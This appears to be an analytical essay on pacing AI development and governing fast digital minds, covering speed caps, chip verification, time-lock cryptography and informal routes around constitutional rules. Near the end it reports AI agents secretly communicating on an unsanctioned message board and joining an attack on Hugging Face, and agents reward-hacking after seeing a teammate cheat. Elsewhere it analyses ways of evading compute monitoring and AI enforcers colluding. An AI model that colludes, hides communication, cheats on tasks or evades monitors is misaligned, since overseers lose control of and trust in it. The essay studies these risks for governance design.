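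Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence at the same time, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that companies should remain liable for harm they cause and that American states should be free to pass stricter rules.

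If the forecasting model is roughly right, the evidence supports the critics on how much time these waits would gain. It doesn't show whether a longer wait by one company would make the world safer, because that depends on how its rivals respond.

### Limits on capability instead of time

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough. The proposal was published on 30 November 2026, the same day as Amodei's.

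A waiting period ends on a fixed date, even if the tests are unfinished, whereas OpenAI's limits would last until developers had good enough safeguards, however long that took. The limits resemble human-synchronized amendment because both block progress until a condition is met, but here the condition is evidence of safety rather than a human vote. Their weakness is that somebody has to decide when the evidence is sufficient, and the companies have a financial interest in that decision.

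Altman also said the limits could rise as people gained confidence in safety measures and as human abilities grew. In a short comment on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too strong if an independent body decides when to raise the limits, but it is a fair warning if the companies can raise them whenever they like.

The limits also require a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss:

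perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. If it improved to one in three, its perplexity would fall to 3. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, sees three problems with using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, companies could easily manipulate it, and limiting it would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries problems and is rewarded for solving them. Loss measured before this stage doesn't reflect how much the model gains from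 it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think perplexity limits would be useful but weaker than other ways to slow development. They note that a company that wanted to cheat could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think perplexity is harder to manipulate than a written argument that a model is safe, because it is at least a definite number. Pachocki acknowledges other difficulties, including that companies' figures are hard to compare and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

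Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among reasoning models with publicly available weights, newer models scored higher than older ones with the same perplexity on an index combining many benchmarks. Scores at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best scores among these models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this would hold, particularly if companies responded to the limit by putting more effort into what it didn't measure.

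## Verifying and enforcing speed caps and delays

Rules about time, like limits on perplexity, work only if nobody can manipulate the measurements. Enforcing speed caps and waiting periods on digital minds would require showing that the minds run no faster than the law allows, that the clock timing each wait is correct, and that nobody applies a new rule before its effective date. Each of these needs its own evidence, because confirming that every mind runs at a legal speed doesn't show whether a court applied an amendment two months early.

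### Finding the chips

Nobody has a way to measure a mind's speed from outside, so enforcement would probably start with hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements on AI. It divides verification into tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure that declared chips aren't used to break the agreement.

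New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. A registry could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how companies would document every transfer while inspectors checked that factories were not making undeclared chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

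Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

The table shows how the visible signs of a data centre become less noticeable as it gets smaller. The last column assumes that a digital mind needs 10^15 operations per subjective second, roughly what one Nvidia H100 chip can do in a second. It also assumes that the mind's work can be divided perfectly among many chips.

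| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Visible signs | Minds it could run at ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a small building | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container | None, but one mind at ratio 100 |

In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Small sites are also hard to spot in electricity records, because a steady load of 0.1 megawatts looks like that of an ordinary mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10-megawatt figure rests on a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

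These limits matter more for a speed cap than for a treaty against superintelligence. If building a superintelligence takes 100,000 chips, the treaty can still work if a site with 1,000 goes undiscovered. Under the table's assumptions, those 1,000 chips could run one mind for 246 subjective years during a 90-day wait. That mind would have few votes, but it could draft amendments and plan negotiations for a whole faction.

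### Measuring speed inside a data centre

Inspectors can learn much more about a site they are allowed to enter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which countries accept continuous on-site verification of declared chips. Instruments outside the chips would measure power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues think these readings would provide only clues, and that real assurance would probably also need some combination of tamper-proof cameras, inspectors and monitoring built into the chips. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

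Chips could also have limits built in. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two would limit the speed or precision of a chip's calculations, and five would limit how quickly chips exchange data. Limiting data exchange may be more useful for a speed cap. An operator can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, but a very fast mind spread over 1,000 chips needs those chips to pass results to each other constantly. The limit would have little effect on a population of slow minds that each fit on one chip.

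None of these measurements gives a speed ratio. A power meter shows roughly how many operations a data centre performs, but not whether they come from many slow minds or a few fast ones. To find out, inspectors could use a method from the AI proposals and rerun part of a declared workload on hardware they trust. If an operator declares that a mind lived through ten subjective hours between noon and one o'clock, inspectors could pick a random minute from that hour, rerun the computation from a saved state, and check that it produces the recorded result and contains ten subjective minutes.

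Speed would be easiest to measure in a brain emulation, because the simulation has to keep track of simulated time. If its neurons go through ten seconds of activity in one second of real time, it is running at ten times the speed of a biological brain. AI systems built in other ways have no such internal clock, so inspectors would first need an agreed measure of their thinking.

### Why a compute cap drifts

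A legislature might avoid these difficulties by capping operations per second and treating the cap as a rough limit on speed. But the cap would allow higher speeds as minds became more efficient. Suppose a data centre holds 100 minds that each need 10^15 operations per subjective second. A cap of 10^18 operations per second limits them to ten times human speed. If engineers then run the same minds with a tenth of the operations, the cap allows 100 times human speed.

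| Operations per subjective second | Speed under a fixed cap of 10^18 | Subjective length of a 90-day wait | Cap needed to hold the speed at 10 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 10 | 2.5 years | 10^18 | about 1,000 |
| 10^14 | 100 | 25 years | 10^17 | about 100 |
| 10^13 | 1,000 | 246 years | 10^16 | about 10 |

At the rate of improvement that Aguirre cites for image recognition, each tenfold gain would take about two and a half years. Digital minds that did the research themselves might take less time.

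As the last column shows, a lower cap is harder to enforce. Inspectors who began by looking for sites with 1,000 chips would end up looking for sites with ten. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the same problem in agreements on AI, and conclude that the search for hidden computing power would fail before chip tracking or inspections did.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, explains that governments can't easily stop the drift at its source because research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to chips. As that research continues, any computing power that a restriction doesn't cover can do more, at least for those who have the latest algorithms. Carlsmith thinks this could significantly limit how long a restriction lasts, especially between countries that don't trust each other.

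Lowering the cap would also be unfair to minds that had not become more efficient. An emulation that still needed 10^15 operations per subjective second would slow from ten times human speed to human speed when the cap fell to 10^17, while more efficient minds would notice no change. A regulator could instead register how many operations each mind needs and measure again after every software update. But that would require access to the software, which may be its owner's most valuable secret. Carlsmith sees a similar problem with international safety evaluations, which may be hard to carry out unless countries share algorithms and other sensitive information.

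Adjusting the cap should not require a constitutional amendment. If only one amendment were allowed a year, efficiency could improve 2.5-fold before the cap was corrected. The constitution could instead set the speed ratio and let an agency recalculate the compute cap every month, though this would make the agency a target for capture.

### Puzzles that take time to solve

A waiting period depends on a clock, and a digital mind knows only the time its computer reports. After one day, whoever controls the computer could tell the mind that 90 days had passed. Humans can check a calendar, but they might want proof that an automated system will not activate an amendment early. Cryptographers have tried to measure time with calculations that nobody can speed up.

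Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. An ordinary code with a short key would not work, because a thousand computers could try different keys at once. Their puzzle instead forces the solver to square a number over and over, where each squaring needs the result of the one before. It works as follows:

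1. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*.
2. The creator estimates how many squarings a computer can do per second, *S*, and multiplies by the desired delay in seconds, *T*, to get the number of squarings, *t*.
3. The key is hidden behind the number a^(2^t) mod *n*, which is what remains after squaring *a* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*.
4. The creator publishes *n*, *a*, *t* and the hidden key, then destroys the primes.

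A small example shows why the creator doesn't have to wait. Let *p* = 11 and *q* = 23, so *n* = 253, and suppose the puzzle is to square *a* = 2 ten times modulo *n*. The solver gets 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and finally 71, the answer. The creator knows the primes and can calculate (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 220. Dividing the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 by 220 leaves 144, and 2^144 mod 253 is also 71. With ten squarings this saves almost no work, but with a trillion the creator's exponent would still be below 220.

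A society could lock the key that activates an amendment inside such a puzzle. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human would not solve it any sooner, because both would square numbers at the same speed on the same chip. The delay depends on the speed of the best single computer, which the puzzle's creator has to guess.

The puzzle's delay also begins only when someone starts computing. If nobody starts a ten-year puzzle until five years after it is published, it will be solved about 15 years after publication. Rivest and colleagues therefore thought the method best suited to delays of under a month.

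### LCS35

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary by sealing a time capsule, to be opened when somebody solved a puzzle meant to last another 35 years. In a later talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained how he had set the puzzle's length. He estimated that a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings per second. He then assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, which gave a total of about 80 trillion squarings.

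Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 time-lock puzzle on 15 April 2019. Rivest (2019) reports in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* that the calculation took three years and three months with ordinary software. A team using a chip that can be configured for one task finished on 10 May after only two months.

| Computer | Approximate squarings per second | Time for the whole puzzle |
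|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 845 years |
| Rivest's forecast for 2034 | 195,000 | 13 years |
| Fabrot's software | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
| The second team's chip | 15 million | 2 months |

The rates in the last two rows are the number of squarings divided by the time each solver took. Fabrot's program was about four times as fast as Rivest had expected computers to be in 2034, and the second team's chip was nearly 80 times as fast as he had expected.

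Rivest remarked that the target had been right to within a factor of two. That is true of the 20 years between the party and the solution, but most of those years passed before Fabrot began. The puzzle had a more serious fault as a clock, because two groups working at the same time took very different amounts of time to solve it. If a legislature had calibrated a 90-day puzzle to the speed of Fabrot's software, the second team could have opened it in less than five days, leaving the humans in the earlier land titles example little time to notice the amendment.

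According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), Rivest has since issued a new puzzle, which should take until at least 2034 to solve.

Anyone who worked out the two primes could skip the squarings. In September, Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor an 896-bit number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). LCS35 used a number of about 2,048 bits, which is still too large for conventional computers to factor (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Rumours in November that AI had broken encryption that relies on such numbers were false, according to Martin (2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). But unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly led America's National Security Agency to urge an immediate move to newer encryption (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*).

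Digital minds running at 1,000 times human speed would have 246 subjective years to look for a shortcut to a 90-day puzzle, so it may not be safer than a 35-year puzzle, even though it gives human mathematicians less time to find one.

### Delay functions that anyone can check

In most time-lock puzzles, only the creator can check an answer without repeating the work. A verifiable delay function is a calculation that takes a set number of sequential steps and has only one correct answer, which anybody can confirm quickly (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2019, *Verifiable Delay Functions*). Citizens could use one to check that somebody had done the computing before an amendment took effect.

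The function proves that the steps were done, but not how long they took. For some purposes this hardly matters. A lottery could draw its winning number from closing share prices and add an hour-long calculation, so that a trader couldn't work out in time which last-second trades would produce a win. If the trader might have a computer ten times faster, the organizers can make the calculation ten times longer. Boneh and colleagues warn that using such functions to prove a document's age is much more fragile, because someone with a computer ten times faster could make a forged history look ten times older than it is.

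A waiting period has the same difficulty. To guarantee humans 90 days against an opponent who can do the calculation ten times faster, the calculation must take 900 days on ordinary computers. Honest digital minds would then wait almost 2,500 subjective years for an amendment that the opponent could activate after 246 years.

Even the number of sequential steps can be uncertain. The Ethereum Foundation designed a delay function called MinRoot so that no attacker could compute it more than twice as fast as the standard version. In three days, a group of cryptographers found that about 33 million processors working in parallel could speed up its central calculation. Two similar functions had the same weakness (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024). Larger numbers could block this attack in theory. But in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, Herold, Kadianakis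 and colleagues did not recommend using delay functions in Ethereum, and wrote that researchers don't yet know which attacks to look for. The attack would take an extravagant number of processors today, but a large digital economy might have that many to spare.

### Clocks that people keep

Rivest and colleagues recommended a different method when precise timing is essential. Trusted agents would each publish a new secret on a schedule, such as once an hour. To lock a message until a given date, someone would split its key into shares and lock each share with a secret that one of the agents was due to publish then. The agents would not need to store the message or know what it contained.

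A network called drand now does something similar. drand's *Timelock Encryption* describes it as a reference clock, with each scheduled release tied to a particular time. According to drand's *What is Timelock Encryption?*, the network launched with 22 computers run by 18 organizations, and any 12 of the computers could together produce the key. Faster hardware does not bring the release forward, because the release depends on the time rather than on finishing a calculation.

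But 12 dishonest computers could produce every future key at once, and if 11 stopped working, the rest could not produce any. In a mixed society, humans could run 11 of the 22 and digital minds the other 11. Neither side could then release a key early without the other's help. Either side could also block an amendment forever by refusing to take part. If the constitution's drafters did not intend to give each side this veto, a court could hold a spare set of keys for use after the 90 days.

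Human signatures could also serve as a clock. If an amendment needed 90 officials to sign it in person, each on a different day, it would take at least 90 days however fast the digital minds ran. This is a crude version of human-synchronized amendment. An election works in much the same way, because millions of people have to go to the polls. The clock would fail if the officials agreed to sign on the same afternoon or let AI assistants sign for them.

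| Clock | What it waits for | What could make it fast | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-lock puzzle | A number of squarings | Faster chips, or finding the primes | Nobody does the computing |
| Verifiable delay function | A number of steps | Faster chips, or a parallel shortcut | Nobody does the computing |
| Key-release network | A scheduled time | 12 of 22 computers collude | 11 of 22 computers stop |
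| Human signatures | People acting on different days | Signers collude or hand over their keys | Signers refuse |

For a legal waiting period, the last two seem much better, because a society can choose who keeps the clock but can't know how fast the best computer will be. Puzzles might still be useful as a backup with a short delay, in case everyone who held the keys disappeared.

### Checking that nobody applies a rule early

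A correct clock protects humans only if courts, police and registries follow it. Automated systems could be built to accept a new rule only if it came with a key released on the rule's starting date, much as a blockchain timelock prevents a change from executing early. A land registry built this way would reject an order to cancel humans' land titles if the order arrived on day 30 of a 90-day waiting period.

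Officials who use their own judgment are harder to check. They could record which version of the law each decision relied on, and auditors could look for decisions that relied on an amendment before its waiting period ended. The records would need reliable dates, which the agents that Rivest and colleagues proposed could supply by signing a digital fingerprint of each document together with the current time. A time stamp on the amendment would also show when the wait began and whether anyone had changed the text since.

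A decision made before the waiting period ends should have no legal effect, even if nobody notices until later. But cancelling it may not undo the harm. If a registry wrongly gave a farm to a digital mind running at 1,000 times human speed on day 30 and returned it on day 60, the farmer would have lost a month's work, and the digital mind would have had the farm for 82 subjective years.

### Inspectors that forget

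Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including privately owned computers. They mainly want to protect digital minds, whom somebody could otherwise imprison, copy or kill without anyone outside the computer knowing. An inspector with the access this requires could see how fast a mind was running, but could also read its thoughts.

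The proposed remedy is an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to a computer, report whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it worked. For a speed cap, the inspector could report only "compliant" or "not compliant".

Privacy is compromised if the inspector's report can include anything beyond its finding, or if somebody keeps a copy of the inspector from before it forgot what it saw. Enforcement fails if the program on the machine is not the one everybody examined, or if the inspector has seen only some of the hardware. Both sides would therefore want to watch the inspector being loaded and erased, which brings back some of the human supervision the inspector was supposed to replace.

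Forgetting also complicates appeals, because a mind accused of running too fast could not question an inspector that no longer remembered the reasons for its finding. The operator could keep an encrypted record of the computation for a second inspector to examine if the mind appealed. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide, so the law would have to require operators to unlock such records.

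### Treaty bots

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that two parties could leave enforcement to a "treaty bot", an AI system engineered to carry out an agreement. Exact copies could stay committed to the same terms indefinitely. A bot might guarantee that no amendment affecting human property took effect within 90 days, no matter who later gained power. They think a treaty bot would need at least human-level intelligence for many purposes.

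Two parties that distrust each other could build the bot together, in a form both could understand. This fails if one party can't detect hidden functions or weaknesses added by the other. Alternatively, the less sophisticated party could design the bot, and the more sophisticated one could inspect and accept it. This keeps the more sophisticated party from adding hidden functions that the other would miss, but it fails if the less sophisticated party can't build a bot that does the job.

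Humans would probably be the less sophisticated party, so building a bot jointly with much faster minds would be risky. The second method looks better for simple tasks. Human programmers could write a small program that compared an amendment's starting date with the calendar and withheld the key if it was too soon, and digital minds could easily check it. But without help from digital minds, humans might be unable to design a bot that could decide whether a complicated amendment would weaken human property rights.

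A bot that enforces rules too well is also dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman note that the same technology could enforce minority rights or tyrannical rule. If the treaty contained a mistake, its enforcers would keep applying it. A bot that enforces waiting periods would therefore need to accept changes to its instructions, under the same safeguards as changes to the waiting period itself.

### Who polices fast enforcers

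If digital police had to obey a cap of 10 times human speed, they might be too slow to catch an offender running at 1,000 times. Exempting them would give them an advantage over everyone who obeys the cap. An enforcer running at 1,000 times human speed would experience about 11 months during a human supervisor's eight-hour shift.

Bostrom and Shulman recommend that several groups jointly supervise and control autonomous AI security forces, with active measures to prevent coups. For speed enforcement, one group of digital minds could monitor the chips and another could review its reports. Neither would be allowed to change laws or own land. The groups would need different designs, because copies of the same mind would probably make the same mistakes and could easily collude.

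Enforcers don't have to be fast if the important controls act on hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable once all chips are in monitored facilities, because an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. Humans could keep control of that switch. Cutting power would pause every mind at the site, including innocent ones. If the computers had saved the minds' states, the minds would lose time but not their lives. Even so, the authority to use the switch would need strict limits.

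The right penalty is also unclear. A mind that ran at 1,000 times human speed for one day, under a cap of 10 times, would live through 1,000 subjective days instead of 10. Pausing it for the next 99 days would bring its average speed back to the cap, but it would keep whatever it had learned. Punishing individuals may not deter a group whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its goals. Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming sanctions at such a group's goals, or at whoever created its members. For example, if a faction broke the cap to prepare an amendment, a court could cancel the amendment and make the faction start again.

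### When one country refuses

If one country caps digital minds at ten times human speed and its neighbour allows 1,000 times, the first country could match its neighbour's total thinking by running 100 times as many minds. It would still fall behind in work that has to happen in sequence, which could include weapons research and negotiations with the neighbour.

Countries could refuse to sell chips to a country that doesn't comply with a speed cap. Scher and Thiergart describe a shared system of export controls, under which sales to listed countries would need a licence from an international authority. They add that such agreements seem difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break them. A country could accept the cap, import chips for five years, and then expel the inspectors. It would keep the chips, which would run faster minds as software improved.

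Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours trying hard to build the ability to restrain AI development. His main worries about international restraint are that it could concentrate power in whoever runs the system and let authoritarian governments gain ground. A speed cap carries both risks, because an agency able to inspect every computer in the world would be extremely powerful, and a cap that only democracies obeyed would leave them slower than their rivals.

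Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how countries such as the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement, and what should happen after a violation. Those questions may be harder than the technical ones. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of minds with shared goals could spread across several countries and survive action by any single country. If one country enforced the cap, the group could do its urgent thinking in another.

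Waiting periods work much better than speed caps when other countries refuse to take part. A country can make its own amendments wait 90 days whatever its neighbours do, because its amendment office only has to keep a calendar and check the text. A faction could have its amendment written abroad at 1,000 times human speed, but humans at home would still have 90 days to read and reject it. The waiting period would not protect them from a neighbour's own laws, or from a neighbour that had used its speed to become strong enough to ignore their laws.

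## Agreement, reinterpretation and action outside the amendment process

Amendment rules on human time can control when a constitution's text changes, but digital minds could still settle a change among themselves beforehand or get the same result without changing the text. Scheuerman expected slow amendment to push change towards courts and executives, and AI researchers would similarly turn to older models during Amodei's waiting period. Human politicians, judges and landowners have found many such ways around slow rules.

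### Agreement before anyone files a proposal

Swedish politicians settled the main terms of their present constitution more than three years before it took effect. In August 1971, members of a royal commission that had been working since 1966 met in the town of Torekov. They agreed that the king would keep his throne but lose his part in forming governments. Parliament still had to vote twice, with the 1973 election in between. Shortly before the second vote, prime minister Olof Palme remarked on how little debate there had been. He attributed this to years of inquiry and repeated talks between the large parties, not to a lack of interest. Some critics on the right raised late objections on the king's behalf, but the constitution took effect on 1 January 1975.

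The Riksdag's *The Instrument of Government* explains that Sweden's amendment rule is meant to leave time for reflection, and that the parties have reached constitutional amendments through compromise and broad consensus. At Torekov, the parties did much of that reflection before the formal procedure began.

A 90-day wait would not stop digital minds from reaching agreement outside the amendment process. Neither would a limit of one amendment a year, because they could negotiate a package of changes and submit it as that year's amendment. A speed cap would at least make rival factions negotiate more slowly. But it would barely delay copies of one AI whose goals don't refer to itself, such as preserving forests rather than becoming rich. Bostrom and Shulman note that such copies would have identical motives, so they would have little to negotiate.

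Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them, because some negotiations fail due to threats and brinkmanship rather than poor reasoning. Rival digital factions might therefore need many subjective years to agree, but humans would find it hard to split them once they had agreed. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that institutions may need revising if they rely on people coordinating badly, as campaign finance laws do. Supermajority requirements are probably another example, because copies of one mind could easily meet them.

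Keeping digital minds apart would not reliably prevent agreement among them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

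### New readings of an old text

In *The Irrelevance of Constitutional Amendments*, Strauss (2001) argues that the American constitutional order would look little different today if it had no formal amendment process. Child labour is an example. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against it, holding that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not extend to conditions in factories. Congress proposed an amendment in 1924, but according to Katz, in *Why Write?*, anti-feminist and anti-Communist propaganda helped stop the states from ratifying it. Congress then restricted child labour by ordinary law in 1938, as part of the New Deal. In 1941 the Court upheld that law and overruled its earlier decision, although the wording of the commerce clause had not changed.

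Denning and Vile, in *The Relevance of Constitutional Amendments*, accept that amendments are often neither necessary nor sufficient for constitutional change, but argue that they still matter. The history of slavery supports them. Before the Civil War, nearly everyone in American politics agreed that the Constitution barred the federal government from interfering with slavery in the states, and that only a formal amendment could change this. A rule with one agreed meaning seems harder to reinterpret than a vague one, so humans would have good reason to want their property rights written in precise terms.

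But precise drafting may not be enough. Katz describes how, after the Civil War, the Supreme Court narrowed the new amendments until they did very little for the people they had freed. A court of digital judges could do the same to a human property right without changing its text. Rate limits and waiting periods would not apply, because nobody would have filed an amendment, and a speed cap would only slow the judges down.

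### Rules that nobody uses

A rule can also lose its force because officials stop applying it. Albert, in *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, calls this constitutional desuetude. It occurs when political actors knowingly leave a written rule unused for a long time and publicly reject it, until it no longer binds them even though its text stays in place.

Albert's example is Canada, whose constitution still lets the federal government annul provincial laws. Ottawa last used this power in 1943, to annul an Alberta law that banned land sales to enemy aliens and to Hutterites, a religious minority. Federal governments have since come to regard the power as obsolete.

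Digital officials could reach that point quickly. At a speed ratio of 1,000, they would experience a period as long as the 83 years since Ottawa last used its power in about 30 calendar days. If humans had no reason to invoke a right for a month, digital officials might come to see it as obsolete. Albert's definition also requires public rejection, so disuse alone should not be enough, but fast officials could publicly reject the right too. A constitution could prevent some of this by measuring disuse in calendar years and by providing that an unused human right stays fully in force.

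The amendment procedure can weaken in the same way. Bloom and Tebbe point out in *Countersupermajoritarianism* (2015) that citizens can change how they change a constitution, and that a written procedure can fall out of use while an unwritten one becomes normal. Katz argues that this has already happened to the amendment procedure in the United States, which people now use mainly to lobby on single issues. If digital minds got used to changing foundational rules through courts or agencies, humans might be left with a veto over a procedure that was no longer needed to change those rules.

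Current AI agents can also stop following a rule that is still in force. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 94% of agents cheated on a programming task after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Every agent's instructions forbade cheating. One of the models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated.

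### Legal workarounds

*Constitutional Workarounds* (Tushnet, 2009) describes a way to avoid a constitutional rule while leaving it in force. A workaround arises when there is strong political pressure to reach a goal, some part of the constitution fairly clearly forbids the direct route, and another route seems comfortably consistent with the constitution.

The United States Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House of Representatives. *Workarounds in American Public Law* explains that the Senate regularly gets around this rule by taking any bill the House has passed, deleting its text and inserting its own taxes. In 2009 the Senate did this with a House bill on tax credits for military home buyers, which became the Affordable Care Act, the Obama administration's health insurance reform.

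Other workarounds are still only proposals. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, states would give their presidential electors to the winner of the national vote once enough states joined. Langsam (2025), in *The Compact Clause and the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*, notes that this would keep the Electoral College in name but replace it in practice. Supporters turned to the compact after attempts at a constitutional amendment failed.

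A digital legislature that could not cancel human land titles could pass an ordinary tax equal to the land's full rental value. The owners would keep their titles but lose the income. Waiting periods and limits on amendments would not apply to the tax, and a speed cap would delay it only by the time the legislators needed to think of it and vote.

Courts sometimes stop workarounds. When the Biden administration used a workplace safety law to require vaccination or testing at large companies, the Supreme Court blocked the rule, and one justice dismissed it as a legislative "work-around". But *Workarounds in American Public Law* argues that judges who care about a rule's purpose should be more tolerant of workarounds when the obstacle is outdated or no longer serves its original purpose. Digital judges might sincerely believe that a 90-day wait meets this test, since they would experience it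 as 246 years of obstruction. Humans would probably think the wait was still serving its purpose.

### Private contracts and rival institutions

Private agreements can achieve what a constitution forbids the government to do. In 1917 the Supreme Court struck down a law in Louisville, Kentucky, that stopped Black people from moving into homes on mostly white blocks. White owners in many cities then relied on covenants, which are promises attached to a property, in this case promises not to sell or rent it to Black people. Courts enforced these covenants, so they had much of the same effect as the banned laws. The Supreme Court ended court enforcement in 1948.

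Digital minds could similarly agree never to trade with any human who refused to sell them land. This boycott would leave property law unchanged, and neither a waiting period nor a rate limit would affect it. A speed cap would slow the drafting of the contracts but would not affect the boycott once it had begun.

A group can also build a new institution and abandon the old one. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required all 13 states to agree to any amendment, and no amendment ever passed. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 wrote a new constitution that would bind only the states that ratified it and would take effect once nine had done so. Rhode Island, which had refused to send delegates, did not ratify it until 1790, when little of the old system remained. Digital minds with their own courts, money and police could leave a human-speed constitution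 in the same way.

The table shows how quickly digital minds would live through the time each of these human changes took. The conversions assume that every participant is digital and that nothing has to wait for a human election or an economic crisis, so actual changes could take longer.

| Change | Human time | At ratio 1,000 | Under a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish commission reaches the Torekov agreement | 5 years | about 2 days | 6 months |
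| Supreme Court reverses itself on child labour | 23 years | 8 days | 2.3 years |
| Canada's power over provincial laws goes unused | 83 years | 30 days | 8.3 years |
| Senate replaces and passes a House bill | 77 days | under 2 hours | 8 days |
| Covenants outlast the ban on racial zoning | 31 years | 11 days | 3.1 years |
| Philadelphia convention writes a constitution | 115 days | under 3 hours | 12 days |

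At a ratio of 1,000, all six would fit inside a 90-day wait, but under a cap of 10, only the Senate's bill and the Philadelphia draft would. Speed caps are therefore more useful against informal change than against formal amendments, which a calendar rule can delay less intrusively. They would still be a weak defence, because six months or three years of warning helps humans only if they can do something about the change.

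### What a delay can still do

A waiting period meant to make digital minds deliberate fails if they have already agreed. If it is meant to give humans time to respond, it hardly matters whether the digital minds agreed an hour ago or a subjective century ago. Similarly, Sweden's Communists took no part in the commission's work but could still campaign against its proposal in the 1973 election.

Responding to a finished deal is harder, though. Humans who arrive after the bargaining may find nobody left to persuade, and each clause they dislike may be a concession that one faction made to get another clause. A society could require an amendment's sponsors to publish their side agreements when they file it. Courts could also refuse to enforce any contract that depended on the amendment until the waiting period ended. Treaty bots might enforce such contracts privately, but they could not register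 a transfer of land without the registry's cooperation.

A waiting period for an amendment can also start on its filing date, but a slow change in how officials treat a rule may have no such date. The permanent human office suggested earlier could partly solve this problem if it had the power to declare that a practice had changed and start the waiting period.

### Vetoes and regular confirmation

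A human veto lets humans block any formal amendment they recognize as harmful. It does not apply to a new interpretation, a tax or a boycott unless the law extends it to them, and each extension gives humans more control over the everyday life of digital minds.

Digital minds could also try to talk humans out of using their veto. Bostrom and Shulman think powerful AIs might find humans easy to persuade, and suggest placing special interfaces or "guardian AIs" between them. But if every human relied on exact copies of the same guardian, a digital faction could steal one copy, spend subjective years testing arguments on it, and then use whatever worked on all the others. Humans would be safer with guardians of several different designs.

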